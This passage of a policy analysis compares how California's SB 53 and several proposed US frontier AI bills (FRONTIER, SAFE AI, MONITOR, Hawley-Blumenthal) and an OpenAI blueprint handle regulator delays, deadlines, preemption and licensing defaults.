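California, for example, would lose its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. The legislature wrote the main duties into the law itself. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

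No agency had to write a rule before these duties began. The office has to set up a way of receiving reports, but the law itself requires developers to report, so a company couldn't easily use the lack of a form as an excuse for not reporting. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also lets the office accept federal incident reporting rules as a substitute if they are at least roughly as strict, so the state duty stays in place until a federal one is ready to replace it, which is the reverse of the July bill's order.

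Much of the FRONTIER Act's text on frameworks and incidents closely follows California's SB 53, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion in its definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 needs no rulemaking, and the bill follows that approach for published frameworks. But the bill makes the duty to report incidents depend on the agency, which SB 53 does not.

SB 53 can't be late, but it requires little of developers. They set their own thresholds, no outsider has to check their work, and no agency can raise the requirements as models improve. For companies that had already published frameworks, the main change was that breaking one became illegal. A state department recommends updates to the law's definitions, but only the legislature can make them. Several states are now trying other versions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that Illinois passed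 a frontier safety bill shortly before the June draft appeared.

Statutory duties work best for things a legislature can describe completely, such as publishing a document or reporting a theft. A good test for biological uplift is harder to describe, so Congress needs an agency to write one, but the July bill lets the agency postpone that work indefinitely.

### What the November revision changed

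The revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE and MONITOR bills do not preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, a developer that benefited from a federal agency's delay would still have to obey California law, and other states could add their own assessment duties if the federal government never licensed a verifier.

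The change removes most of what developers could gain from delay. It also removes one reason for them to want the federal system finished, since finishing it would no longer free them from state laws. Congress could have kept that incentive by preempting each kind of state law only once the matching federal duty was in force.

The revised bill still relies on private verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three new bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Their comparison doesn't cover its rulemaking deadlines, so the dates worked out above are based on the July text. Any scheme that depends on licensed verifiers needs a backstop date for the first licence, or another body to do the assessments until a verifier is licensed.

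### Eighteen months under the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, called the act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

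The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast.

Eighteen months is a tight deadline, since the FDA had the same period to write its food safety rules and missed it by years. A shorter deadline would mainly be missed sooner, unless the bill also set interim requirements for developers. But duties that start on a fixed date can't be delayed the way the July bill's assessments could. If CAISI had no standards ready by September 2028, its evaluators could still test models and the Secretary could still block one, but developers would not know in advance what result counted as a pass.

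CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The bill allows but does not require CAISI to impose these rules, so an unwilling centre could decline to do so without missing a deadline.

The draft's liability rules depend much less on the regulator. They would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Once the rules took effect, a victim could sue even if CAISI had written no standards, as borrowers could have sued mortgage lenders under the Dodd-Frank default. Developers might then press for clear federal standards that they could follow to show they had been careful. Liability is a poor substitute for testing for catastrophic harm, since a company can't pay for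 damage larger than its worth.

### Bills that would make a model wait

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If the regulator were late, developers would have to wait, as chemical companies have since 2016, so they would have a strong reason to demand more staff for the regulator.

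MONITOR also relies on independent verifiers, but a shortage of them would have the opposite effect from a shortage under the July FRONTIER bill. Under the July bill, a model went unrestricted if no verifier was available to assess it. If approval under MONITOR depends on a verifier's work, that model could not be released. An agency that licensed no verifiers could therefore keep new models off the market without ever deciding that one was dangerous. Developers would probably complain to Congress within weeks.

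The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the Energy Department to set up an AI testing programme within 90 days of enactment, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Staff would test models for weaknesses, help outsiders evaluate them, and give developers feedback. The bill would also ban the sale of an advanced system until it meets the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

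If the department didn't set up the programme, no system could show that it met the criteria, and a strict reading of the bill would keep every new system off the market. This harsh default would take effect after only three months. A developer would argue that it can't break a duty to pass a test that doesn't exist, and a judge might well agree. The bill would be clearer if it settled that question. The short deadline also makes the threat less believable, because people would expect Congress to postpone a ban that halted the whole industry over one department's delay, as the EU postponed its high-risk duties.

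The bill's other main deadline would require the department to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight of advanced AI within 360 days, by 24 February 2028 on these dates. The options could include licensing, a new agency and even nationalisation. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research group that worries about superintelligence, praises the bill for taking that prospect seriously and thinks the plan would push Congress to act. But Congress could ignore the plan, and nothing would happen if the department never sent it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gives the programme's purpose as supplying Congress with data and insights for federal oversight, so permanent standards would still need another law.

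### OpenAI's proposal to release without an evaluation

OpenAI proposed the reverse default in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint of 2 June 2026. CAISI would evaluate models before release, but if the evaluation was late, the developer could release the model anyway. This is approval by default, the system Congress abandoned for new chemicals in 2016.

The proposal has a reasonable purpose. Frontier models lose value quickly, so a licensing office that is understaffed or has political reasons to stall could ruin a company through delay alone. A time limit also puts some pressure on CAISI to finish.

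But the company that benefits from a late evaluation would also control much of what CAISI needs to finish it. A developer could answer questions slowly, send a changed version of the model near the end of the period, or submit several models at once. These delays would not have to be deliberate, and late data from companies also slow the EPA's chemical reviews. Pausing the deadline while CAISI waits for a developer would remove the temptation to delay, but it would lead to arguments about when an answer is complete.

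In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line markup for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that key duties in the blueprint depend on methods that don't yet exist. CAISI would have to invent some of its tests after the evaluation period had begun, which makes late evaluations more likely. The models that raise the newest questions would take longest to evaluate, so they would be the most likely to go on sale without a finished evaluation.

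An emergency power like the one in the July FRONTIER bill would not reliably catch them. To use it, the Commerce Secretary would need evidence that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the unfinished evaluation was supposed to provide that evidence.
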